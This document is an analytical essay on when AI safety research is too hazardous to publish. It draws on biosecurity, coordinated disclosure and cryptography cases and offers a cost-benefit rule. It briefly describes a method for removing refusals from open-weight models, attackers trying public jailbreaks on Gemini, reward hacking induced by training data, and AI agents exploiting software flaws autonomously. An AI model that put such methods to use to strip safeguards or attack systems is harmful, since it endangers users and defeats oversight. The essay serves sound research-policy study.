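Suppose that a test has 200 questions and that a model would get 40% of them right without having seen them. If it has memorised 60 answers from its training data and gets 40% of the other 140 right, its score is

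(60 + 0.4 × 140) / 200 = 58%.

(The numbers are invented.) The extra 18 percentage points come entirely from the leak. The error would make the model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, and safer than it is on a test of safe behaviour. The second result is worse because a developer might then release the model.

Ordinary prose might also do harm if AI models are trained on it. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a forum post, cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model on documents about reward hacking (gaming the measure that scores the model instead of doing the task). The model then did more of it. The post concludes that publishing descriptions of how AI systems might misbehave could make them more likely to do so.

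That goes well beyond what the experiment showed. Anthropic's researchers trained a model on a concentrated set of documents they had written for the purpose, while a real paper is a tiny part of a model's training data. If the effect does matter in practice, the developer can filter such papers out, which would hinder safety researchers much less than keeping their papers private.

### How much published research is of these kinds?

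Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, give a sense of proportion. Their main purpose was to find out whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people, but to do so they had a language model sort 69,290 conference papers by subject. It identified 2,182 safety papers, which divide as follows:

| Main subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
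| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Control, deception, dangerous-capability tests and biorisk | 28 | 1.3% |
| Everything else | 573 | 26.3% |

Only one of the papers was mainly about biorisk, and 11 were about tests of dangerous capabilities. So the weapons examples that dominate discussion of hazardous research represent very little of the work presented at these conferences.

Attacks are much more common. The language model also recorded each paper's methods, and it classified 21.4% of the papers, or about 467, as designing attacks. Most of these are presumably red-teaming papers, so the two percentages should not be added. An attack on a small research model may not work against a commercial system, and the count does not show how many papers released anything that does.

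The count covers the main tracks of ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. It leaves out preprints, journals, workshops, company reports, and special tracks for datasets and benchmarks. The 1.3% figure probably understates how much of this work exists, because tests of dangerous capabilities often appear in company reports and test sets often appear in the dataset and benchmark tracks. The labels are also based only on titles and abstracts. When a second language model labeled which papers were centrally concerned with safety or ethics, its labels matched the first model's only moderately after correcting for chance.

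### Who gains more from publication?

A detail that could help attackers can also be one that defenders need. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out a framework of four questions for judging whether publishing a piece of research would help attackers or defenders more.

1. *Would attackers get the knowledge anyway?* They may already have it, discover it soon, or learn it from each other. The more likely this is, the less publication adds.
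2. *Can attackers use it?* They have to notice the research, understand it, and have the skill and equipment to apply it.
3. *Can defenders use it?* Publication helps them if they did not already know about the problem, and if it leads more people to work on a solution.
4. *Does a fix exist, and will it spread?* Some problems have no good solution. Others have one that is too expensive or slow to reach everybody who needs it.

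The first two questions are in tension because an attacker with very little skill cannot use the research, while one with a great deal would have found the same thing without it. Publication therefore makes the most difference to attackers with intermediate skill, whom Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone".

The first question is about discovery outside the scientific community, so it excludes the common defence that another researcher would have published the same result. Everyone in a field could use that defence at once. *RedRFT* (2025), a toolkit for comparing automated red-teaming methods, is an example of the defence in practice. In response to a required checklist question about safeguards against misuse, the paper says that the methods it reproduces were all public already and that the original papers had found no high risk of misuse.

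The argument that a method is already public is fair when judging the marginal risk of one release, but it is circular as a policy for a whole field, because each paper can cite the one before it as justification. Even when every method in a toolkit is public, gathering them into one package can save an attacker a lot of work.

The framework assumes that there are attackers and defenders, so it works well for weaknesses in safeguards. It is of little use for a test set that loses its value. It is also harder to apply to methods that increase capabilities, because the "attacker" may be a respectable company that is also one of the main defenders.

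### Why software flaws are a poor guide

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote partly because AI researchers were borrowing conclusions from computer security, where many people favour disclosing flaws. They accept that disclosure often helps defenders in that field, because attackers have a good chance of finding a software flaw themselves, the software's maker can usually write a patch, and an update can deliver it to millions of computers. The threat of publicity also gives slow companies a reason to fix flaws sooner.

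AI research may have none of these features. It can give attackers a new ability instead of exposing a flaw in a product, and the attack may target human judgement, which nobody can update quickly.

Two of the cases they discuss come from 2019. In February, OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, a program that writes text, because it feared misuse. A few months later, Zellers and colleagues built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, and argued for releasing it as a defence. Grover could tell its own articles from real ones with 92% accuracy, while the best of the other detectors reached 73%.

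Releasing Grover was like disclosing a software flaw together with its patch. But a detector protects readers only if the websites they use run it and act on the results, and only while forgers keep using similar models. OpenAI later offered a general detector for AI-written text but withdrew it in July 2023 because it was not accurate enough. On the fourth question, then, the fix was partial and was not widely adopted.

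Some safety results resemble software flaws. If a company runs the only copies of a model, it can repair a specific defect in the model's safeguard centrally. The analogy is weakest for downloadable models, because the company can't repair other people's copies this way. Safeguards may also be harder to patch cleanly than programs, since a change that stops one input may not stop a similar one.

### Two papers compared

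*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measures how easily people can influence the answers of AI search engines by posting material online. The paper acknowledges that someone could use its methods for manipulation, but says that firms already sell this service, so attackers have little to learn. The skill required also matters less, because a would-be manipulator can buy it. Defenders have more to gain, because search companies and regulators need measurements to judge how serious the problem is. A handful of companies run the search engines and can change them for every user, although manipulators will presumably adapt.

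All this favours publishing the measurements, but not the tools. People can already buy manipulation, but that doesn't justify giving them the tools for free. The authors say they will not release the templates they used to generate content.

A study by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) is a harder case. It examined how 13 downloadable chat models represent refusal, and showed that anyone with a model's weights could use the finding to stop the model from refusing requests. On the first question, people could already remove refusals from such models by training them further. The answer to the second counts against publication, because the new method was simpler and the researchers conceded that it made misuse slightly easier. On the third, other researchers learned how fragile these safeguards were, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to release a model's weights. On the fourth,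 later models might resist the method, but developers can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

Publication was defensible mainly because the answer to the first question was yes. If the paper had revealed the only way to remove a model's refusals, the lack of a fix would have been a strong reason to withhold the details. By contrast, there would still be a case for publishing the search measurements even if the manipulation were new, provided the companies had time to respond.

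### Have attackers used safety research?

Companies that run AI services can see what attackers type into them, and their threat reports are the best available evidence. In the cases Google has described, attackers used plenty of public material, but none of it was an AI safety paper.

Fortune (2025) describes a Google report in which one group tried several publicly available jailbreaks on Gemini, Google's AI model. TechTarget adds that such attempts failed and that Google had seen no original or persistent ones. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that none of the state-backed groups Google tracks directly attacked a leading AI model during 2025. They used Gemini for more ordinary purposes. The Chinese group APT41, for instance, repeatedly gave it the instruction pages of open-source tools and asked for explanations.

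The closest example to misuse of published research is in the May 2026 edition. Attackers experimented with an add-on for an AI coding assistant that draws on more than 85,000 real software flaws, collected by a Chinese website between 2010 and 2016. Another group, APT45, sent thousands of prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether published demonstrations of them worked. Both groups used open data in the ordinary way, though its publishers would not have chosen them as users.

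Much misuse of AI requires no research. Campus Technology's *Researchers Provide Breakdown of Generative AI Misuse* (2024) describes a study of about 200 incidents reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Impersonation and other uses of people's likenesses were the most common forms of misuse, and most incidents required very little technical expertise.

This record is limited. Google can see an attacker's prompts but not what he has read, and an attacker who took an idea from a paper has no reason to mention it. Someone who misuses a downloaded model on his own computer leaves no record with any company. The lack of a documented case makes frequent and obvious misuse of safety papers less likely, but it is only weak evidence against rare or skilful misuse, which could do the most damage.

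### Has publication led to fixes?

The evidence of defensive benefit comes mostly from single cases. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed that outsiders could recover a hidden part of some commercial models. They told the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. *AMT-X* (2026), a paper on testing models over several turns of conversation, reports finding specific flaws in live services, telling the providers, and confirming the repairs before publication.

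In both cases the companies acted on a private report, so the repairs directly support telling developers about a flaw, but only indirectly support publishing it. Publication may have helped other developers whose products had the same weakness, but nobody seems to have counted how many. The prospect of a paper may also have encouraged the companies to act.

Google has reported using what it learned from watching attackers to strengthen Gemini and the filters around it. A company with millions of users has this information whether or not academics publish, while a small developer has to rely much more on public research.

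Publishing a study also helps defence when it leads researchers to abandon an unreliable method or find a fix for bad behaviour in a model, and there are some well-known examples. But no one has drawn a sample of safety papers and checked how many led to a fix. Without such a sample, the records of benefit and harm cannot be compared, and neither supports a confident estimate of how often publication helps or harms.

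### Do AI agents remove the need for rare skill?

Authors could once worry less about Shevlane and Dafoe's second question, because few people could make a method work from a machine learning paper, and most of those who could had little interest in misusing it. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can now write much of the code.

AI agents can enlarge or shrink the Goldilocks zone. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 groups would like to misuse some result. Without agents, 5 would discover it themselves and 15 could apply it after reading the paper, so publication helps the other 10. If agents can turn the paper into working code, perhaps 60 groups could apply it, and publication helps 55. But agents might also help groups make the discovery. If 40 could now do so without the paper, publication helps only 20. Agents therefore make publication riskier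 when they are good at following instructions but poor at original research, and secrecy achieves less once they are good at both.

Attacks on ordinary software provide the best evidence so far. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one AI system exploited software flaws without human input. The flaws already had patches, so information about them was public, but the victims had not installed the patches. The November 2026 edition of Google's threat report describes attackers moving from simple prompts to groups of autonomous AI agents. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that both criminals and state-backed groups increasingly use AI to automate their attacks and carry out more of them.

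An attacker's skill has also become a less reliable sign of how dangerous he is. After a year of investigating attackers who used AI, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, questioned the traditional assumption that technical sophistication shows how much risk an attacker poses. However, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, Cisco Talos' study of how attackers work with AI, found that their results still varied widely with what they knew.

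Agents are well suited to exploiting software flaws because they can try an attack, see at once whether it worked, and try again. They can test many safety results the same way, for example by checking whether a model still refuses a request. A paper that explains a method clearly but omits the code may therefore give much less protection now than its authors expect. Broken code, which Chu and colleagues found in many safety test sets, is also less of an obstacle, because agents can make many of the repairs that once took a specialist.

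Defenders also use agents. Google has one that looks for flaws in software and another that writes fixes. These agents help with the fourth question only if people install the fixes, which they had not done in the attacks Markovic describes.

Biological weapons are different, because someone still has to do the laboratory work. An agent can explain a procedure and answer questions about it, but it can't supply materials or laboratory skill. The legal risks of running or publishing the most relevant experiments also make it hard to know how much its advice helps. The old assumption has weakened most for harm that a person can do entirely at a computer, including defeating safeguards and altering downloaded models.

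## How do biology, computer security and cryptography decide what to withhold?

Biologists have mostly tried to stop dangerous experiments before they start, because they found it hard to remove details from a finished paper. Computer security researchers tell the maker of faulty software first and publish once there is a fix. Cryptographers usually publish their attacks, but in December 2026 two AI companies withheld some because the systems at risk will take a long time to replace. AI safety researchers can borrow from all of these practices, but each depends on conditions that their field only partly meets.

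### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories each made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led the work at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to find out whether it could cause a pandemic and which genetic changes health officials should watch for.

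The NIH had helped pay for the research, and the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to read the manuscripts before *Science* and *Nature* published them. In December 2011 the board recommended that the papers keep their general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details needed to repeat the experiments, much as the elephant researchers withheld their coordinates. The board could only advise, but the journals' editors were willing to consider the cuts if the government found a way to get the full text to scientists and health officials who needed it.

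No such system existed, and nobody managed to build one in time. In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened a group, mostly flu specialists, that favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The advisory board met again in March to consider revised manuscripts and changed its mind, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revisions had made it clearer that the viruses were less deadly in ferrets than some members had feared, and the board had also heard that the genetic details could help with surveillance. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result.

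The Dutch government then required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his manuscript abroad, and granted the licence in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with their methods included.

Gated access was the compromise most people could have accepted, but it failed largely because no one had set it up in advance. An academic AI safety researcher who discovers late in a project that her methods section is hazardous would face much the same problem. A company is better placed because it can restrict a result from the first day and already controls who sees its internal documents.

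### The horsepox paper

A few years later, David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta assembled horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. The project cost about $100,000. They hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine and had funding from the drug company Tonix. Critics feared that the paper would help someone recreate smallpox. Vaccination had eradicated the disease by 1980, and only two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, officially hold the virus.

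Evans's defenders replied that specialists already knew it could be done, because other scientists had built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. Their argument that publication added little risk is stronger for the finding than for the method. News reports had described the result for six months before the paper came out, but the paper added a worked example with the steps in order.

Two leading journals rejected the paper. *PLOS ONE*'s committee on dual-use research judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, and the journal published it in January 2018.

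When authors can try one journal after another, the most permissive one decides. Suppose that each journal has an 80% chance of refusing a particular hazardous paper and that the authors are willing to try five. The chance that at least one accepts it is

1 − 0.8^5 = 67%.

(The figures are invented, and real editors' decisions are not independent of each other.) AI safety researchers have even more outlets, including forums, code-hosting sites and their own web pages, where they can post work without an editor reading it first. A journal or conference that refuses a hazardous safety paper may therefore only delay its release.

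### Smith and Sandbrink's critique of open science

Preprints weaken a journal's veto further. Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, examined how open research practices affect the risk of accidents and misuse. They think more openness in most of biology would probably help with biological threats by making science more efficient and reliable, but they worry about a small, dangerous subset.

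For that subset, Smith and Sandbrink describe two problems. The first is that a journal can ask for changes before a paper appears, but its review comes too late if the authors have already posted a preprint. The second is what authors release alongside the text. Code that saves a scientist months of work can do the same for people who intend harm. Smith and Sandbrink argue that wider availability of software, datasets and protocols could increase the risk from research with potential for misuse, and give the engineering of viruses as an example.

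For hazardous data and code, Smith and Sandbrink recommend repositories that check who is requesting access, or interfaces through which people can use a tool without getting a copy. For preprints, they want earlier oversight. Many advocates of open science already encourage preregistration, in which researchers record a study's plan before they begin. Smith and Sandbrink point out that this would also be a convenient time to assess whether the study is too dangerous to do.

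Gabrielle Samuel, a social scientist at King's College London, doubted how much any of this could achieve. infoDOCKET's *Making Science More Open is Good for Research—but Bad for Security* (2022) quotes her as saying that "people who want to do harm will probably do harm" even under good governance, and that one can only try to mitigate the harm. Her objection is strongest for a determined state laboratory and weaker for attackers of intermediate skill, for whom publication matters most in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework.

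Neither side has much data. Smith and Sandbrink reason from how the practices work and do not count cases of misuse. According to *Embrace experimentation in biosecurity governance*, people who introduce new ways of governing biology often do not evaluate them or compare them with others. AI safety researchers who copy a biosecurity rule may therefore adopt one whose effect nobody has measured.

Preregistration would also be harder to use as a safety check in AI. An experiment on a dangerous virus needs a specialised laboratory and months of preparation, which leaves time for a review, whereas an AI agent can design and run a machine learning experiment in an afternoon. A review at the start is more realistic for expensive projects, such as training a model to behave deceptively, where someone has to approve the computing budget anyway.

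### Biology in 2026

In March 2012, while the bird flu papers were still unpublished, the US government introduced a policy for reviewing federally funded work on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. Officials who found a serious risk could ask the researchers to remove details from a paper, and in extreme cases they could end the funding or classify the work. A broader policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025.

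The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", work that could make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, in countries such as China and Iran. It also told agencies to suspend such funding within the United States until the new policy was ready. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The White House missed its September deadline and had not published a replacement by the end of 2025, so laboratories faced these penalties even though officials had not defined the restricted research in detail.

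The order mainly concerns which experiments scientists may do, and it leaves decisions about publication largely to authors and journals. Its power comes from grants, so it has little effect on privately funded work abroad, such as the horsepox project. A similar rule for AI safety would miss much of the field, because the companies that run the most hazardous tests fund those tests themselves.

Preprint servers also screen papers for potential harm. Screeners at bioRxiv look for biosecurity risks, among other harms. Those at medRxiv also consider whether a paper could endanger patients or the public if people acted on it and it turned out to be wrong. Either server can decline a paper and leave its authors to take it to a journal. But screening usually takes a day or two, which is too short for a thorough security review, and the screeners may never see code posted on another site. AI safety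 papers mostly go to arXiv, whose moderators check that a submission is on topic and of scholarly interest. Its published policies describe no comparable screen for dual-use research.

These filters also affect the citation evidence. The 36% and 62% advantages came from papers that bioRxiv had agreed to post, and many of the data-sharing figures came from PLOS, which has a committee for dual-use cases and allows authors to withhold sensitive data. The studies therefore measure the citation advantage of openness for research that somebody had already considered safe to publish, and contain almost no information about hazardous research.

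In February 2026, researchers argued in *Science* that biologists should sort new data that could train AI models into "biosecurity data levels", and more than 100 scientists endorsed the idea. Most data would stay open. The tightest controls would apply to a narrow set of measurements that link a pathogen's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. A model cannot easily learn those links without such data, which takes slow and expensive experiments to produce. The proposal covers only new data because nobody can withdraw data that is already public.

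This plan is plausible because the data is scarce, but only some AI safety data is scarce in the same way. Expert-written answers to questions about weapons take months and a lot of money to produce, so withholding them denies an attacker something valuable. An automated program, however, may need only a few hours to rebuild a collection of inputs that defeat a safeguard.

### How coordinated disclosure works

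In computer security, the usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a weakness first tells those who can fix it and publishes after an agreed delay. The process normally goes like this:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the company or project that makes the software. If the vendor is hard to reach, an organisation such as the CERT Coordination Center in Pittsburgh can pass the report on.
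2. The vendor checks it. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, explains that no report gets a verdict until a member of the team has read it and tried to reproduce the problem.
3. The two sides agree on a date. Many finders set a limit in advance. Google's Project Zero, for example, allows 90 days.
4. The vendor writes a patch and may share it under embargo, a promise of secrecy until the agreed date, with companies that need time to prepare.
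5. The vendor releases the patch and a public warning together.
6. The finder publishes the technical details, often some weeks later, once people have had time to update.

This works for the reasons Shevlane and Dafoe gave for disclosing software flaws. A known vendor can patch them, and the prospect of publicity makes a slow vendor hurry. The deadline also protects the finder's interest in publishing, since she delays her paper by a few weeks instead of abandoning it.

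### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In 2026, researchers using AI tools found that two flaws in it could let an outsider take control of a server. The rushed response that followed is a good test of coordinated disclosure, because the process broke down shortly before the end even though the vendor cooperated and the finders behaved well.

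A PHP developer had noticed the first signs of the more serious flaw in 2024. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security team considered several fixes, each of which might break other software, and could not agree on one. Nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw, so work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay a "structural failure". The team had no deadline because no outsider was waiting to publish.

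That changed on August 11, 2026, when the security firm Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and another firm, Wiz, reported further ways to exploit it on August 24. The team made the fix its top priority and had it ready 71 days after the first report. Proof that an attack was possible probably mattered at least as much as deadline pressure.

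Two reports on one day are weaker evidence than they might seem that attackers were also about to find the flaw. According to Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, Calif was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI program, so both finders were examining the same software at the same time with unusually good resources.

The PHP project publishes source code, but most people get PHP from someone else, such as Debian, Red Hat or a cloud hosting company, so the patch then had to pass through these distributors. Dusch, who worked on the fixes, told Barnes that the team also had to bring in firewall companies to protect sites that were slow to update. The distributors and firewall companies all had to know something about the problem before the public did.

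Each addition makes a leak more likely. If every organisation has a 99% chance of keeping the secret, six of them will all keep it with probability 0.99^6 = 94%. With sixty, the probability is

0.99^60 = 55%.

(These numbers are invented too.) On October 20, two days before the planned release, screenshots about the flaws spread online. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes several leaks that day, after which the security company watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP moved its release up to October 21.

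The leak also misled defenders. Daubois found that the most widely repeated advice addressed only the less serious of the two flaws. None of the write-ups he read mentioned the temporary protection that the official warning listed first for the more serious one. People who followed the rumours could have wrongly believed they were safe.

On the day of the release, one distributor, Chainguard, published its fixed version more than six hours early. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified this. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) rejects those reports as unsound, but *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attempts had begun on October 17, so the facts are still in dispute. If attackers already had the method, the early patch protected Chainguard's customers with little added risk to anyone else. If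 they did not, it gave them a head start against everyone still waiting for a fix, because a patch shows where the flaw was. Dusch warned that people can now turn a patch into an attack much faster than before.

*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on October 21. By the end of the month, the wave of mass hacking that many had feared was "largely averted", according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026). In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the industry had overreacted. The outcome alone cannot settle that, because a successful emergency response and a false alarm can both end with very few attacks.

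Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that the project fixed seven more critical flaws in November, including one left over from an incomplete October fix. AI has also added to the vendor's work by producing more reports to check. Between July 1 and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 confirmed vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

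### Can AI safety researchers use coordinated disclosure?

Whether the conditions hold depends mostly on who runs the model.

| Condition | PHP | Model on a company's own servers | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone to tell | The PHP security team | The company | The original developer, but not everyone with a copy |
| A fix | A patch, though the first one was incomplete | A change to the model or its filters, which may miss similar attacks | A safer new version |
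| Delivery | Through many distributors | To all users at once | Only to people who choose to switch |
| Can outsiders study the fix? | Yes, by comparing versions | Only by testing the service | Yes, by comparing versions |

For a hosted model, coordinated disclosure should in some ways work better than it did for PHP. The company can install the fix itself, without a long chain of distributors who might leak it, and attackers never receive a patched file to compare with the old one. OpenAI and Google made such repairs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the leak in their commercial models.

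Disclosure deadlines are harder to apply to AI safeguards because the company may not know how to fix the flaw. PHP's developers could identify the faulty code, even though correcting it meant changing 390 files. An AI company whose safeguard fails may be able to block the reported inputs without understanding why they worked. Publishing on day 90 may then expose a weakness that the company has tried in good faith and failed to repair, but waiting indefinitely would remove the pressure to repair it.

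If a weakness affects every leading model, the researcher has to tell several vendors, and they may fix it at different times. The Frontier Model Forum gives its members a private channel for such reports, but developers who aren't members would hear later. With a downloadable model, an embargo can only give the developer time to warn users and prepare a new version.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

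Cryptographers design methods to keep messages and payments secret, and they test one another's designs by attacking them in public. They come to trust a method after it survives years of attempts to break it. Publishing an attack is therefore a normal part of making the field safer, particularly when nobody yet depends on the method.

Anthropic followed that custom in July 2026 with *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes new attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic found the attacks with its Claude Mythos Preview model, and neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to get good at this work. Engineers were still moving to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should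 resist attacks by quantum computers, and could still drop a weak candidate.

Later that year, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in cryptography that people already rely on. The companies reported them to the US government and issued a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). According to the statement, the weaknesses come from the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public, and are not present in the post-quantum standards. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks of this kind.

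In both July and December, Anthropic had used AI to find attacks on cryptography, but the attacks differed in whether someone could use them against a system in service. A similar distinction would make sense in AI safety, where an attack on a small research model is usually less dangerous than the same attack on a product with millions of users. But it is less reliable there, because an attack developed on one model sometimes works on others.

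Even a warning that omits the details reveals some information. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US agencies announced on December 2 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing. In a post that Tsai (2026) reproduces in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, he wrote that he couldn't share all the details, but told people to assume that the problem concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older methods. Engineers could use that advice to decide what to replace first, but everyone else could also learn from it where to look for the problem.

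Withholding the details made the warning harder to judge. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to change encryption methods quickly. Outsiders cannot tell how serious the weaknesses are or check that the new standards avoid them, so for now they have to trust two companies and a few governments.

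Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports caution of this kind up to a point. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use and people need time to respond. But she separates care in disclosing discoveries from slowing down discovery itself. In her view no one can assume that mathematical results will stay inside one country or a handful of AI companies, so a pause in legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which the article discloses.)

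Her argument against slowing research also implies that secrecy can achieve only so much. If others will eventually find the weaknesses, withholding the method only gives defenders more time, and the benefit depends on how far they have moved to new standards by then. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Secrecy does not protect messages that someone has already intercepted, and the National Security Agency warns that adversaries are storing encrypted data to read later. The joint statement also sets no deadline for publishing the methods, so outsiders lack the usual assurance that the details will come out.

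The strongest reason for secrecy in this case is that a replacement already exists. Engineers can act on the warning without knowing how the attacks work, because they only need to switch to government-approved standards. AI safety has few ready replacements. If researchers found that a training method used by every major company could leave models unsafe in hidden ways, they could warn the companies to stop using it, but there might be no better method available. People trying to invent one would need to know what had gone wrong.

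## When does the risk of misuse outweigh the gain from publishing?

Authors should withhold a detail when the expected harm added by publishing it exceeds the good others would do with it. For most AI safety papers the added harm is tiny, so authors should publish. For a few, successful misuse would be so damaging that even a 1 in 100,000 chance of it can outweigh a sizeable gain. Citation studies are little help in deciding whether to publish those few.

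### A rule for releasing one more level of detail

Authors have often already decided to publish a finding and are choosing whether to add something to it, such as the data or the code. Let

- *B* be the value of the uptake that the paper would get without the detail,
- *g* be the fraction by which the detail would increase that value,
- *H* be the harm if someone misuses the detail successfully, in the same units as *B*, and
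- *d* be the rise in the probability of that harm if the authors release the detail.

The release gains *g* × *B* and costs *d* × *H* on average, so the authors should release the detail if

*g* × *B* > *d* × *H*.

This is the earlier inequality, *C* × *A* × *p* × *t* × *w* > *R*, rewritten for a single detail. Here *B* is *C* × *w*, *g* is *A* × *p* × *t*, and the risk *R* is *d* × *H*. The two sides are equal at the break-even value, *d* = *g* × *B*/*H*.

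A release can help attackers and also lead someone to fix the problem, so *d* is the net change. If the fix matters more, *d* is negative and the authors should release the detail whatever the value of *g*. (They should then leave the fix out of *B* and *g*, to avoid counting it twice.)

For a worked example, take *g* from the estimates for shared data, 4.3% in the 2024 study of mostly PLOS articles and 14.3% in the French one. The other figures are only illustrative. Let *H* = 10,000 *B*, so that one successful misuse would cancel the good done by 10,000 such papers. The break-even values of *d* are

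0.043/10,000 = 0.0000043 and 0.143/10,000 = 0.0000143.

Suppose a release gives attackers the detail six months before they would have worked it out themselves. If their having it adds a risk of 0.00001 a year, then *d* = 0.5 × 0.00001 = 0.000005.

| | *g* = 4.3% | *g* = 14.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even *d* if *H* = 10,000 *B* | 0.0000043 | 0.0000143 |
| Decision when *d* = 0.000005 | Withhold | Release |
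| Break-even *d* if *H* = 100 *B* | 0.00043 | 0.00143 |
| Decision when *d* = 0.000005 | Release | Release |

For the larger harm, the decision to publish depends on which citation study one accepts. The gain from publishing easily outweighs the risk of the smaller harm under either study, because even the lower break-even value is 86 times *d*.

The example assumes that only the attackers catch up after six months. If another research group is about to publish the same detail, honest readers will also have it by then, so the release gives them only a six-month head start. If the benefit of the detail builds up evenly over five years, that head start is worth a tenth of *g*. The break-even values for the larger harm then fall to 0.00000043 and 0.00000143, and the authors should withhold the detail under either estimate. Anyone who discounts the risk of a release because somebody else will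 publish soon has to discount the benefit too.

### Why a citation gain is a poor measure of *g*

Both percentages are only associations, so neither measures the effect of openness in AI safety. If openness causes half of each association and half of that effect carries over to AI safety, *g* falls to about 1.1% or 3.6%. The detail in the example fails the test at both values.

Estimating *g* from citations can also make it far too small, since developers who use a safety test may never cite it. Other developers can learn from a paper that such a test exists, but they can't use it without the questions. If releasing the questions tripled the paper's useful uptake, *g* would be 2 and the break-even value of *d* would be 0.0002, 40 times the figure in the example.

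Authors would do better to ask who would use the detail and for what. They may know of an outside team that wants to check the result, or a developer that could adopt the method. If they can't think of anyone, *g* is probably small, even if papers with open data get more citations on average.

### Marginal risk and open model weights

The rule uses the *rise* in probability because a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already cause without it. Much of the work on this idea comes from the debate over whether AI companies should let anyone download their models' weights.

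Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, compared the risk of open models with that of closed models and older technology such as web search. An open model that gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the same information is already on the web. They argued that an analysis should identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, give evidence that open models increase the risk, consider how easily people could defend against the increase, and state its assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. Those six may still be right, but they had not shown that open models increased the risk.

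Kapoor and colleagues also analysed two kinds of misuse themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for finding flaws in software, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models could be adapted to depict a particular person with little skill, and victims had already suffered. The weights were public in both cases, so knowing only that a model's weights are public is little help in estimating *d*.

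The conclusion about software is out of date. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search for software flaws with open models. By 2026, attackers were using AI systems that exploited flaws without human input. An estimate of marginal risk should include a date, and researchers who withheld or released something based on an old estimate should review that decision.

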